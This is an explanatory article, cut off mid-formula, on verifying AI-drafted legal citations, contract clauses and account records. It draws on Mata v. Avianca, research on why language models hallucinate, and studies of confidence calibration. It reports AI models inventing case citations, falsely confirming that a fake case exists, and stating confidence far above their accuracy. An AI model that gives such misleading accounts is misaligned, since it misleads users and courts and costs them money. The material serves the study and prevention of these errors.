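# Verifying AI-written citations, contract clauses and customer records before relying on them

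## What has to be true of a citation, a contract clause or a customer record

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft court briefs, contract summaries and replies to customers. People rely on the details in these drafts, such as the name of a case, a notice period or an account balance. Sometimes a detail is a hallucination, a plausible statement by a language model that is false or has no source. Verifying a draft means checking each detail against an authoritative source before anyone files the brief, sends the letter or moves the money.

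*Mata v. Avianca*, a case in the federal district court in Manhattan, made the problem widely known. Roberto Mata sued the airline, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airlines' liability for international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

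In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel used the chat history to reconstruct what followed. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point and got a general discussion with no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT supplied them, with party names, courts, years, page numbers and excerpts of legal reasoning. The lawyers later conceded that six of those decisions do not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing and submitted it on March 1, 2023, after reading it for flow and grammar but without looking up any of the cases.

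Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On April 25 the lawyers handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had written. By then Schwartz had searched for the leading case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it, and had not said so. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that it was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial databases of court decisions.

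Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked whether the case was real. His May 25 affidavit suggested that the answer had reassured him before one of the filings. His June 6 declaration said he asked after Castel first threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the truth. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith. Either way, the answer was worthless as a check because it came from the same process that had produced the case.

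Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He punished them because the lawyers failed to look anything up and stood by the opinions after others had questioned them. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool.

### Models, retrieval and agents

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Training determines these probabilities. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of text, then adjust them again towards answers that people rate as good.

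This loop does not include checking a law report. A federal citation has a fixed format, with two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation such as "F.3d" for the Federal Reporter, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on many thousands of citations can fill each slot with something likely, whether or not there is a decision at that page. It can also reproduce a real citation exactly, and a reader cannot tell a real citation from an invented one by looking. The way developers train and score models helps explain why they fill a slot instead of leaving it blank.

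With retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model writes. Having actual text to draw on helps a good deal, but the search may return the wrong passage or an outdated one, and the model may write something the passage does not support. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools of this type. Vendors have had time to improve their products since those tests. Even so, a lawyer in *United States v. Farris*, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, admitted to using CoCounsel, a tool sold by the company behind Westlaw.

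An agent is a language model that can act by calling tools, such as searches, databases or payment systems. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance the name of a refund function followed by an account number and an amount. A surrounding program detects the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model generates the account number token by token, as with the page number in *Varghese*, so it is usually, but not always, an exact copy of a number earlier in the text.

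### Four questions about the same item

For each kind of item there is a source that settles the matter, its system of record. For a citation this is the published opinion, for a clause the signed contract with its amendments, and for an account detail the live account database. Comparing an item with its system of record means asking four things:

- **Existence:** is there such an item at all?
- **Identity:** is the item found the one named, with every identifier matching?
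- **Support:** does it contain what the text claims, at the place given?
- **Currency:** is it still in force or up to date?

The order matters, since nobody can ask what a decision held before finding the decision.

Most items on the list can be illustrated with actual citations, or attempted citations, from *Mata*. The case cited as *Varghese* does not exist. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court named on the opinion, confirmed that it was not an authentic ruling. A hurried search could still have found something, because the docket number on the opinion belongs to a different case, *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the Federal Reporter citation leads to another court's decision.

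The citation to *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* fails on identity. The Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, so a search by name succeeds, but the lawyers cited a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision, and the page they gave belongs to a case about the Miccosukee Tribe. The citation to *In re Rimstat* in the invented *Varghese* opinion fails on support. *Rimstat* is a real case, and its name, volume and page are correct, but *Varghese* cites it on the bankruptcy stay, and *Rimstat* is a ruling on sanctions for attorney misconduct that doesn't discuss the stay.

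To show why a citation must be current, Castel cites an older case that didn't involve AI. In *United States v. Salameh* (1993), a judge admonished a lawyer for resting an argument on a single decision without disclosing that an appeals court had since vacated (canceled) it. Reading the decision would not have revealed the problem, which appeared only in its later history.

Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes more judgment than the other questions, at least in law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper from the University of British Columbia, argues that a real citation is not enough, because a blog post, a dissent, a trial court's ruling and a controlling statute justify different kinds of claims. A dissent, for example, may contain the exact words quoted but is not binding. For a legal citation, the reviewer therefore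 has to check both what the passage says and what authority it has in the court that will read it.

A company wants to leave a software supplier, and according to an AI summary of the contract, section 9.2 lets either party terminate on 30 days' notice. The file on the company's server has a section 9.2 about termination, so the clause passes on existence. It fails on identity if that file is the supplier's standard form and the parties signed a negotiated version. If the file is the signed copy, but section 9.2 allows termination on 30 days' notice only after the first year and the company is in month four, the summary fails on support. If the first year is over, the clause gives the company the right the summary describes, unless an amendment two years later replaced 30 days with 90, in which case the clause fails on currency.

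An account record can go wrong at the same points. Suppose a customer called Ana Ruiz complains of a double charge, and an AI system drafts a note saying that account 40718 shows a duplicate payment of $480 and a refund is due. Account 40718 exists, but it may belong to another Ana Ruiz with a different email address, and then the refund would go to a stranger. If it is the right account, the two payments may be for separate orders, and then nothing in the record supports the word "duplicate". If the second payment was a mistake, a colleague may have refunded it this morning, and the system may have missed the refund because it was using last night's copy of the database.

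### What a false item costs

In court, the damage extends beyond the person who filed. Castel lists the opposing party's wasted time and money, the court's wasted time, and the client's loss of arguments that real precedents might have supported. The filer may also have to pay. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found that the dollar amounts recorded against lawyers in United States cases of this kind had a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. Those amounts include both penalties and awards of the other side's fees.

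Judges make the same mistake, with more immediate consequences. The other side and the judge can catch a bad citation in a brief before it has any effect, but an order binds people once the court issues it. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), from the law firm Dechert, describes a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Mississippi, in a dispute over state limits on teaching about diversity. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. The order cited an appellate decision that does not exist, misidentified parties, contained invented excerpts of legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people. In October 2026 the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out the preliminary injunction and had the case reassigned to another judge.

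The harm from a contract error usually comes later. The signed text governs even when a summary of it is wrong, so a company that relies on a wrong notice period may be locked in for another year or in breach. Errors in customer records tend to do less harm, but they do it sooner. For example, a payment goes to the wrong person, a stranger receives someone's personal details, or a customer in good standing loses access to an account.

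These requirements matter most when nobody will check the item before it takes effect. A false clause in a draft letter does no harm until someone sends the letter, and that person can check the contract first. If an AI agent issues a refund to the wrong account number, the refund takes effect immediately and the company may be unable to recover the money. An agent can also save a wrong address to the account database, where the next person to check will find the same address and take it as confirmed. When an agent acts directly, the checks a reader could make on a draft therefore have to happen before the tool call.

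### How often this happens in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited count, a public database of court and tribunal decisions from around the world. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December. Charlotin's page showed 1,522 when its newest entry was dated May 29, 2026. The latest exact figure is 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, which Vaquill took from the page after an update of October 10, 2026. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, gives a consistent figure of "more than 2,000" in November.

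The total can only rise, so it is a poor guide to the current pace. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites 574 American cases from the database in the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025, and calls this an acceleration. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The two reports could both be right if new cases peaked early in the year. The later counts may also be low because some recent decisions had yet to reach the researchers.

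Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material and dealt with this in more than a passing remark. He also uses his judgment to include some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Not every entry involves a sanction, and many record only a warning. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer were marked as leading to a professional sanction. People who represent themselves account for 885 American entries, well over half.

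Most of the cases the method leaves out would raise the count. A fake citation produces no decision if nobody notices it or if a party withdraws it before the judge rules, and an opponent's bare accusation does not count. When Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analysed the database in October 2025, it left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned about hallucinations at a hearing, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) counted filings and found over 1,000 with fabricated citations. Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Even a count is hard to find for contracts and customer records, because companies seldom publish such mistakes. Outside the law, researchers have audited 111 million scientific references.

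LawDistrict, a legal services site, analyzed 3,609 documented errors in court filings, according to Legal Reader. Of these, 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% misdescribed real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A clerk who confirmed only that each cited case exists would catch the invented ones but miss nearly all of the other errors.

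## Why a fluent and confident answer can be false

A model can learn the format of a citation from every citation in its training text, but the volume and page number are specific to one case. A model that has not stored them cannot work them out from anything else.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical theory on this difference in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The theory covers pretraining, which produces a base model from a huge collection of text, and post-training, which adjusts that model to give useful answers. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if the text is perfectly accurate. Post-training then leaves many of these errors in place because developers score models in a way that rewards guessing.

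### Judging statements and generating them

The theory starts with a yes-or-no task, "Is it valid?", in which a program labels a plausible statement as either valid or an error. Half of the test statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are false ones chosen at random. A program soon learns to reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" because the spelling breaks a pattern. No such pattern shows whether "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is true, so the program can only guess unless the training text gave the date.

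Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier with a threshold. A statement counts as valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then prove that the model's mistakes as a classifier set a minimum for its mistakes as a writer:

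err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model generates a false statement.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the classifier mislabels ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements among all the plausible ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that those same statements make up.

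The proof adds up the classifier's two kinds of error. Suppose it accepts a share *a* of all the false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a share *a* of what it writes. Suppose the classifier also rejects valid statements that make up a share *b* of the training distribution. A calibrated model puts about the same total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does, which is *b*. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|, and the rest falls on false statements. The model's error rate is therefore at least *a* + *b* − |V|/|E| − δ. Half of the test statements are valid and half are false, so *a* + *b* is twice the classifier's error rate.

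The same bound holds for a model that answers questions, with valid and false answers counted separately for each question. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percentage point. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the statements, the model must err at least a little over 19% of the time, less δ.

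The calibration gap δ is usually small in a base model. Pretraining minimizes a loss that grows when the model gives low probability to text that occurs. If the model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, so training tends to close the gap. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this explanation. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the match worsened after post-training.

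None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make an error. Its δ would be large because its replies would look nothing like its training text. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also points out that models can abstain when uncertain, but that their accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

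### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate a base model's error rate from the training text alone. They calculate the singleton rate by dividing the number of questions that the text answers exactly once by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

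The link between facts seen once and errors comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others that people may ask about probably never appear in it. For those, the base model has only the general pattern that a date usually follows "was born on", so it supplies a date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

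The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the smallest number of false answers to any question. With 364 wrong dates and a billion training examples, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so a singleton rate of 20% means an error rate of at least about 19%, less δ. With only a million examples, the third term grows to almost 12 points, and the minimum is much lower. No proof could raise the minimum by much, because Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate.

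The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. It also assumes that people ask each question in the same proportion as it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher where these conditions fail. Their framework doesn't account for how serious an error is, so a slightly wrong date counts the same as an invented court case.

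A model can also be wrong because it handles a task badly, even when it has all the information. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that first spells the word letter by letter, reliably gets such counts right. Better models can avoid this kind of error, but better reasoning cannot supply a birthday that the model has never seen.

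### Citations, clause numbers and account details

Legal citations, clause numbers and account details have a rigid format but arbitrary content. *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, for example, is cited as 995 F.2d 348. The volume and page numbers can't be worked out from the dispute, because they depend on when the publisher printed the opinion and how many pages came before it. A model that has not stored the numbers will almost certainly get them wrong.

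A clause number depends on how one drafter arranged one contract. There may be only about thirty candidates, so a guess succeeds more often, |V|/|E| is larger and the bound is weaker. Notice periods are even easier to guess because so many contracts use 30, 60 or 90 days. A model that always wrote "30 days" would often be right, which would make its errors harder to notice. An account number such as 40718 is one of 100,000 five-digit strings and should not be in the training text at all, so a model can hardly get it right except by copying it from input supplied by a user or a database search.

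The singleton theorem fits court citations less well than it seems to. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which proved an earlier version of the theorem, noted that references to books and articles usually appear more than once in training text, since authors list them on their CVs and several indexes repeat them. The paper found no statistical reason why pretraining should cause hallucinations about such facts. It suggested that the cause may instead be limited capacity, because even a very large model has to store a great deal besides titles. Well-known court decisions also appear repeatedly, because later opinions and briefs cite them. The theorem is a better match for an unpublished trial court order that nobody has cited since.

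The theorem also does not force errors about a document in the model's input. If a user pastes a contract into the chat, software could in principle check each statement in the summary against the contract and remove those that fail. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models nevertheless add facts that are not in the source, even when the user tells them to use only the source. Retrieval also reduces errors, but a model that has learned to guess is still likely to do so when a search finds nothing useful.

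### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to reply "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, even when the question is someone's birthday and the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

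Kalai and colleagues use two imaginary models to show how benchmarks can reward guessing. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is the same, except that it guesses whenever A would abstain. B scores higher on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining, so a developer who chooses between them by score will choose the one that hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine marked answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer that contains hallucinations.

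"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that every test question should state a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

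The September 2025 paper lists the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which does not fit its own formula. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any probability of being correct above two-thirds, which is lower than the 0.75 threshold. The paper's other examples, a penalty of 1 at t = 0.5 and of 9 at t = 0.9, are correct.

The argument that benchmarks keep hallucinations going has less support than the bound, which is a theorem. The argument depends on how strongly developers train towards benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues do not report a training run in which different scoring reduced hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, Vempala calls it "entirely theoretical". *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in May 2026 under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,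 2026).

Telling a model not to guess may not stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Fluency, internal probability and stated confidence

Fluency only reflects patterns that true and false statements share, but a reader can mistake it for a sign that an answer is true. Internal probability and stated confidence are closer to such a sign, but they differ from each other. Internal probability is the number that the model computes for each token. It partly measures wording, since a model can express one fact in many ways and has to divide the probability among them. Many commercial services do not show these numbers. Stated confidence is text, such as "95%", that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The model generates this text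 token by token, as it does a page number.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured internal probability and stated confidence on the same questions. Their main results cover five small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, these models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their internal probability.

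For Llama-3.2-3B, one of the five models, calibration error was 8.5 points for internal probability and 62.5 points for stated confidence. Calibration error averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers. On easier tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, neither measure was consistently better. Stated confidence was most misleading on the hard questions, where users most need a warning.

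A model can be overconfident and still assign higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested a model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to app developers and runs on the user's device. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.47). About 68% of the factual answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of 80 or more.

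Pandey and colleagues then checked whether anything else about the text revealed the errors. They took 3,019 confident short answers, of which 858 were right, and measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and specific detail. A classifier using all 15 features reached an AUROC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.64 on three similar models from Google, Meta and Mistral, so careful reading would have helped users very little in spotting the errors.

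The researchers also asked 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about something that does not exist. The Apple model gave a confident answer to 69% of them, compared with 26%, 13% and 7% for the other three models. A lawyer who asks what an invented case decided is asking this kind of question. The study is a preprint about one company's small model, and the exact rates may not apply to other models.

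#### Where the accuracy information goes

A model can contain information about its own accuracy that does not appear in its answers. As it processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for two directions in this space, using open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. One direction tracks how often the model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other tracks its stated confidence.

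Miao and Ungar found both an accuracy direction and a confidence direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, positions along the accuracy direction had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means a right angle and 1 means identical directions). Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have usable information about their accuracy but don't express it in words.

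The form of the request also mattered. In a related measurement, Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem, and the similarity reached 0.26. When they asked it to do both in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions were largely opposed. Someone who asks for case law and adds "tell me how sure you are" is making the second kind of request.

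Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced part of the mechanism behind overconfidence in two 3-billion-parameter models. They took conversations in which the model had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, and compared the model's internal activity just before it stated its confidence. They found a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raise the stated confidence. Adjusting these components reduced the calibration error on a set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama-3.2-3B. The adjustment corrects the stated confidence but not the wrong answer. It also requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

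#### Better results from larger models

Stated confidence can be much more informative than these small models suggest. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 trivia questions and dropped one whose answer was disputed. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek. These scores are high, but they are rough estimates because Sonnet made only eight errors and DeepSeek nine. Results on trivia may also be a poor guide to questions about obscure court orders.

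The stated confidence also depended on how the request was worded. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and rephrased the question about confidence, the confidence for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. In a separate test, DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 claims about people's lives and gave a confidence for each. The average was 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for the five that it contradicted. A reviewer would probably not take a confidence of 0.83 as a warning.

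### Agreement across repeated samples

Asking the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, can also help show whether an answer is a guess. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the answers can differ. A fact the model has stored firmly tends to come out the same each time, while a guess tends to change, as the answers about Kalai's birthday did.

Pandey and colleagues drew five samples per question from the Apple model and measured how much the samples agreed. Meyer and colleagues compared each original answer with three more samples. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

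| Study | Model | Questions | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and colleagues | Apple on-device model | Trivia | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Apple on-device model | Math word problems | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash | Trivia | 0.956 | 0.765 |
| Meyer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Trivia | 0.937 | 0.790 |

Agreement was moderately and about equally informative in all four tests, while stated confidence ranged from useless to very good. Agreement may therefore be the better guide for someone who does not know how well a particular model reports its confidence.

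Withholding an answer when several samples disagree can improve results a good deal if the user accepts fewer answers. Pandey and colleagues built a program that did this with five samples. In a test of 76 questions, confident answers to questions with a false premise fell from 75% to under 3%. On factual questions, accuracy rose from 43% to 83% among the answers that remained, but the program answered only 28% of the questions. Taking five samples also requires about five times as much computation as taking one.

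Comparing repeated samples does not reveal an error that the model makes every time. In tests by Meyer and colleagues, four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight appeared again in all three extra samples. Someone who checked only the answers on which the samples disagreed would have missed six of the 17 errors. The samples are not independent, because they come from one model with one set of training data.

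These signals are useful for choosing what to check first. A lawyer with forty citations and one afternoon could ask the AI for authority on each point several times and start with the cases whose names, courts or page numbers change between answers. The other cases still need checking, but they can wait. Meyer and colleagues recommend using confidence to trigger an outside check, and warn that a precise confidence score can make users trust an answer too much.

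### Calibration gives a rate

Even if a model were perfectly calibrated, so that exactly 90% of the citations it gave at 90% confidence were real, a brief with 20 such citations would contain two false ones on average. The confidence scores wouldn't help the lawyer identify the false citations, because all 20 would have the same score. At 99% confidence, the brief would still have an 18% chance of containing at least one false citation, assuming the errors are independent.

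A calibrated confidence score may not distinguish true items from false ones. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, if 94% of a drafting tool's citations were real and it printed "94%" beside every one, it would be calibrated, but the invented citations would have the same label as the real ones.

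The judge who receives the brief will look for the cited opinion at the cited page. A confidence of 94% describes how often the model is right about citations of that kind. Only a search of the court's records can settle whether this particular opinion exists. A higher percentage makes the search less likely to turn up a problem, but the search is still necessary.

### Error rates in drafted court documents

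Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT invents citations when it drafts court documents. They collected real filings that contained AI hallucinations and wrote the kind of prompts that could have produced them. In one prompt, the user lists the facts of a case and asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving a court fee. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

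Liu and colleagues looked up the models' more than 8,000 case citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the case at that volume and page had a different name. For example, a model cited 995 F.2d 348 as *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but the case on that page is *Malcolm*.

About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate dropped to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in 2025. The increase since GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). These rates are minimums, because a real case counted as correct even if it did not support the argument. They apply only to the models and prompts in the experiment, and newer models may do better or worse.

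Even a low error rate per citation can make an error likely somewhere in a document. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. But errors probably cluster, since a model that lacks cases on one point may invent several at once, as ChatGPT did for Schwartz. Fewer briefs would then contain hallucinated citations, but those that did would contain more of them on average.

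The newer models also cite more cases per document, and those cases are less well known. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 was a landmark that other decisions had cited more than 500 times. For GPT-4o, the median number of citations fell as low as 105. A less famous case may suit an argument better, but it takes longer to verify and is less likely to be in free databases.

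## Deciding what to check, against which source, and what each result permits

False details in a draft rarely look wrong, so the reviewer or agent needs a plan that lists its claims, the source that settles each one, and the order of the checks. The plan should also include what to do after each possible result.

### Splitting the draft into claims

A single sentence often depends on several claims. According to the note about Ana Ruiz, account 40718 has a duplicate payment of $480, so a refund is due. The refund is correct only if four things are true, and each can be settled by checking a different record.

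| Claim | System of record |
|---|---|
| Account 40718 belongs to the Ana Ruiz who complained | Customer profile in the live account database |
| The account has two payments of $480 | Payment entries |
| Both payments were for the same order | Order records |
| Nobody has refunded the second payment yet | Refund entries, read live and not from last night's copy |

The first and last claims do not appear in the note, but the refund depends on them. Linguists call such claims presuppositions. A list of only the stated claims would omit the two that, if false, are most likely to result in money going to the wrong person or being sent twice.

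Developers of automatic fact-checkers also split text into claims. When a checker scores a whole response at once, the correct sentences hide a single false one, according to *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026). The software in that paper copies each claim word for word. A model that restates a claim may silently correct it, and the check would then pass even though the draft is still wrong.

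*CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for splitting a sentence into claims: each claim makes one checkable assertion, the claims together cover the whole sentence, every person or thing named in the sentence appears in at least one claim, and no claim repeats another. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) warns that a bad split can lead to a wrong verdict even if every individual check is right. For example, "Either party may terminate on 30 days' notice after the first year" could be split into "either party may terminate on 30 days' notice" and a separate claim about the first year, but the first claim is false without the second. Conditions, dates and exceptions should therefore stay attached to the claim they limit.

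### Evidence from outside the text

Evidence for a claim has to come from outside the draft and the process that wrote it, such as from a published opinion, a signed contract or a live database entry. The model's explanation of its answer is not evidence, and neither is a second answer from the same model.

Evidence is useful only to the extent that it would look different if the claim were false. Suppose a tool invents 10% of its citations. A lawyer asks the tool whether a case exists, and gets a yes for 95% of real cases and 80% of invented ones. A yes lowers the chance that the case is invented only from 10% to 8.6%. If the lawyer instead searches a court database that holds 95% of real cases and produces a misleading match for 1% of invented ones, a match lowers that chance to about 0.1%.

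Asking a model to check its own answers sometimes helps. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had five small open models judge their own multiple-choice answers. On hard science questions, Qwen-7B's self-check had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for its internal probability. On questions about common misconceptions, the self-check raised the AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.67, and for two other models it did no better than chance. A self-check may catch a reasoning error, but it adds little when the model has learned something false or never learned the fact.

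A different model is only partly independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for polling separately trained models because their agreement is informative where their mistakes differ, though shared mistakes limit how informative it can be. Agreement between models, like agreement between one model's repeated samples, cannot replace checking the record.

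A source can also look independent when it only repeats the error. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found references that match no real publication but have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The rate of such entries has risen steeply since 2024. A search hit therefore counts as evidence that a cited work exists only if it leads to the document itself.

### Cheap and decisive checks first

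An item has to pass every check, so checking can stop at the first failure. Ünlüyurt (2025) reviews the mathematics of this problem in *Sequential testing problem*. If the checks are independent, running them in order of effort divided by probability of failure, lowest first, takes the least effort on average.

Suppose looking up a case costs $1 of a reviewer's time and 5% of citations fail this check, so the ratio of cost to failure rate is 20. Checking whether a later court has overturned the case costs $2 and 2% fail, a ratio of 100. Reading the opinion to see whether it supports the argument costs $15 and 10% fail, a ratio of 150. The reviewer should then check the later history before reading the opinion, even though reading is more likely to reveal a problem.

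Check results are not fully independent. For example, an item with a wrong page number is more likely to have other faults. Ünlüyurt notes that finding the best order becomes computationally hard once results depend on each other, so the ratio is only a rule of thumb. Using it saves the most work on drafts with many errors, because if nearly every item passes, the reviewer runs all the checks anyway.

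### When a check pays

Some checks cost more than the errors they prevent. A check pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·r

- p is the chance that the item is wrong.
- d is the detection rate, the share of wrong items that the check flags.
- L is the loss if someone acts on the error.
- c is the cost of the check.
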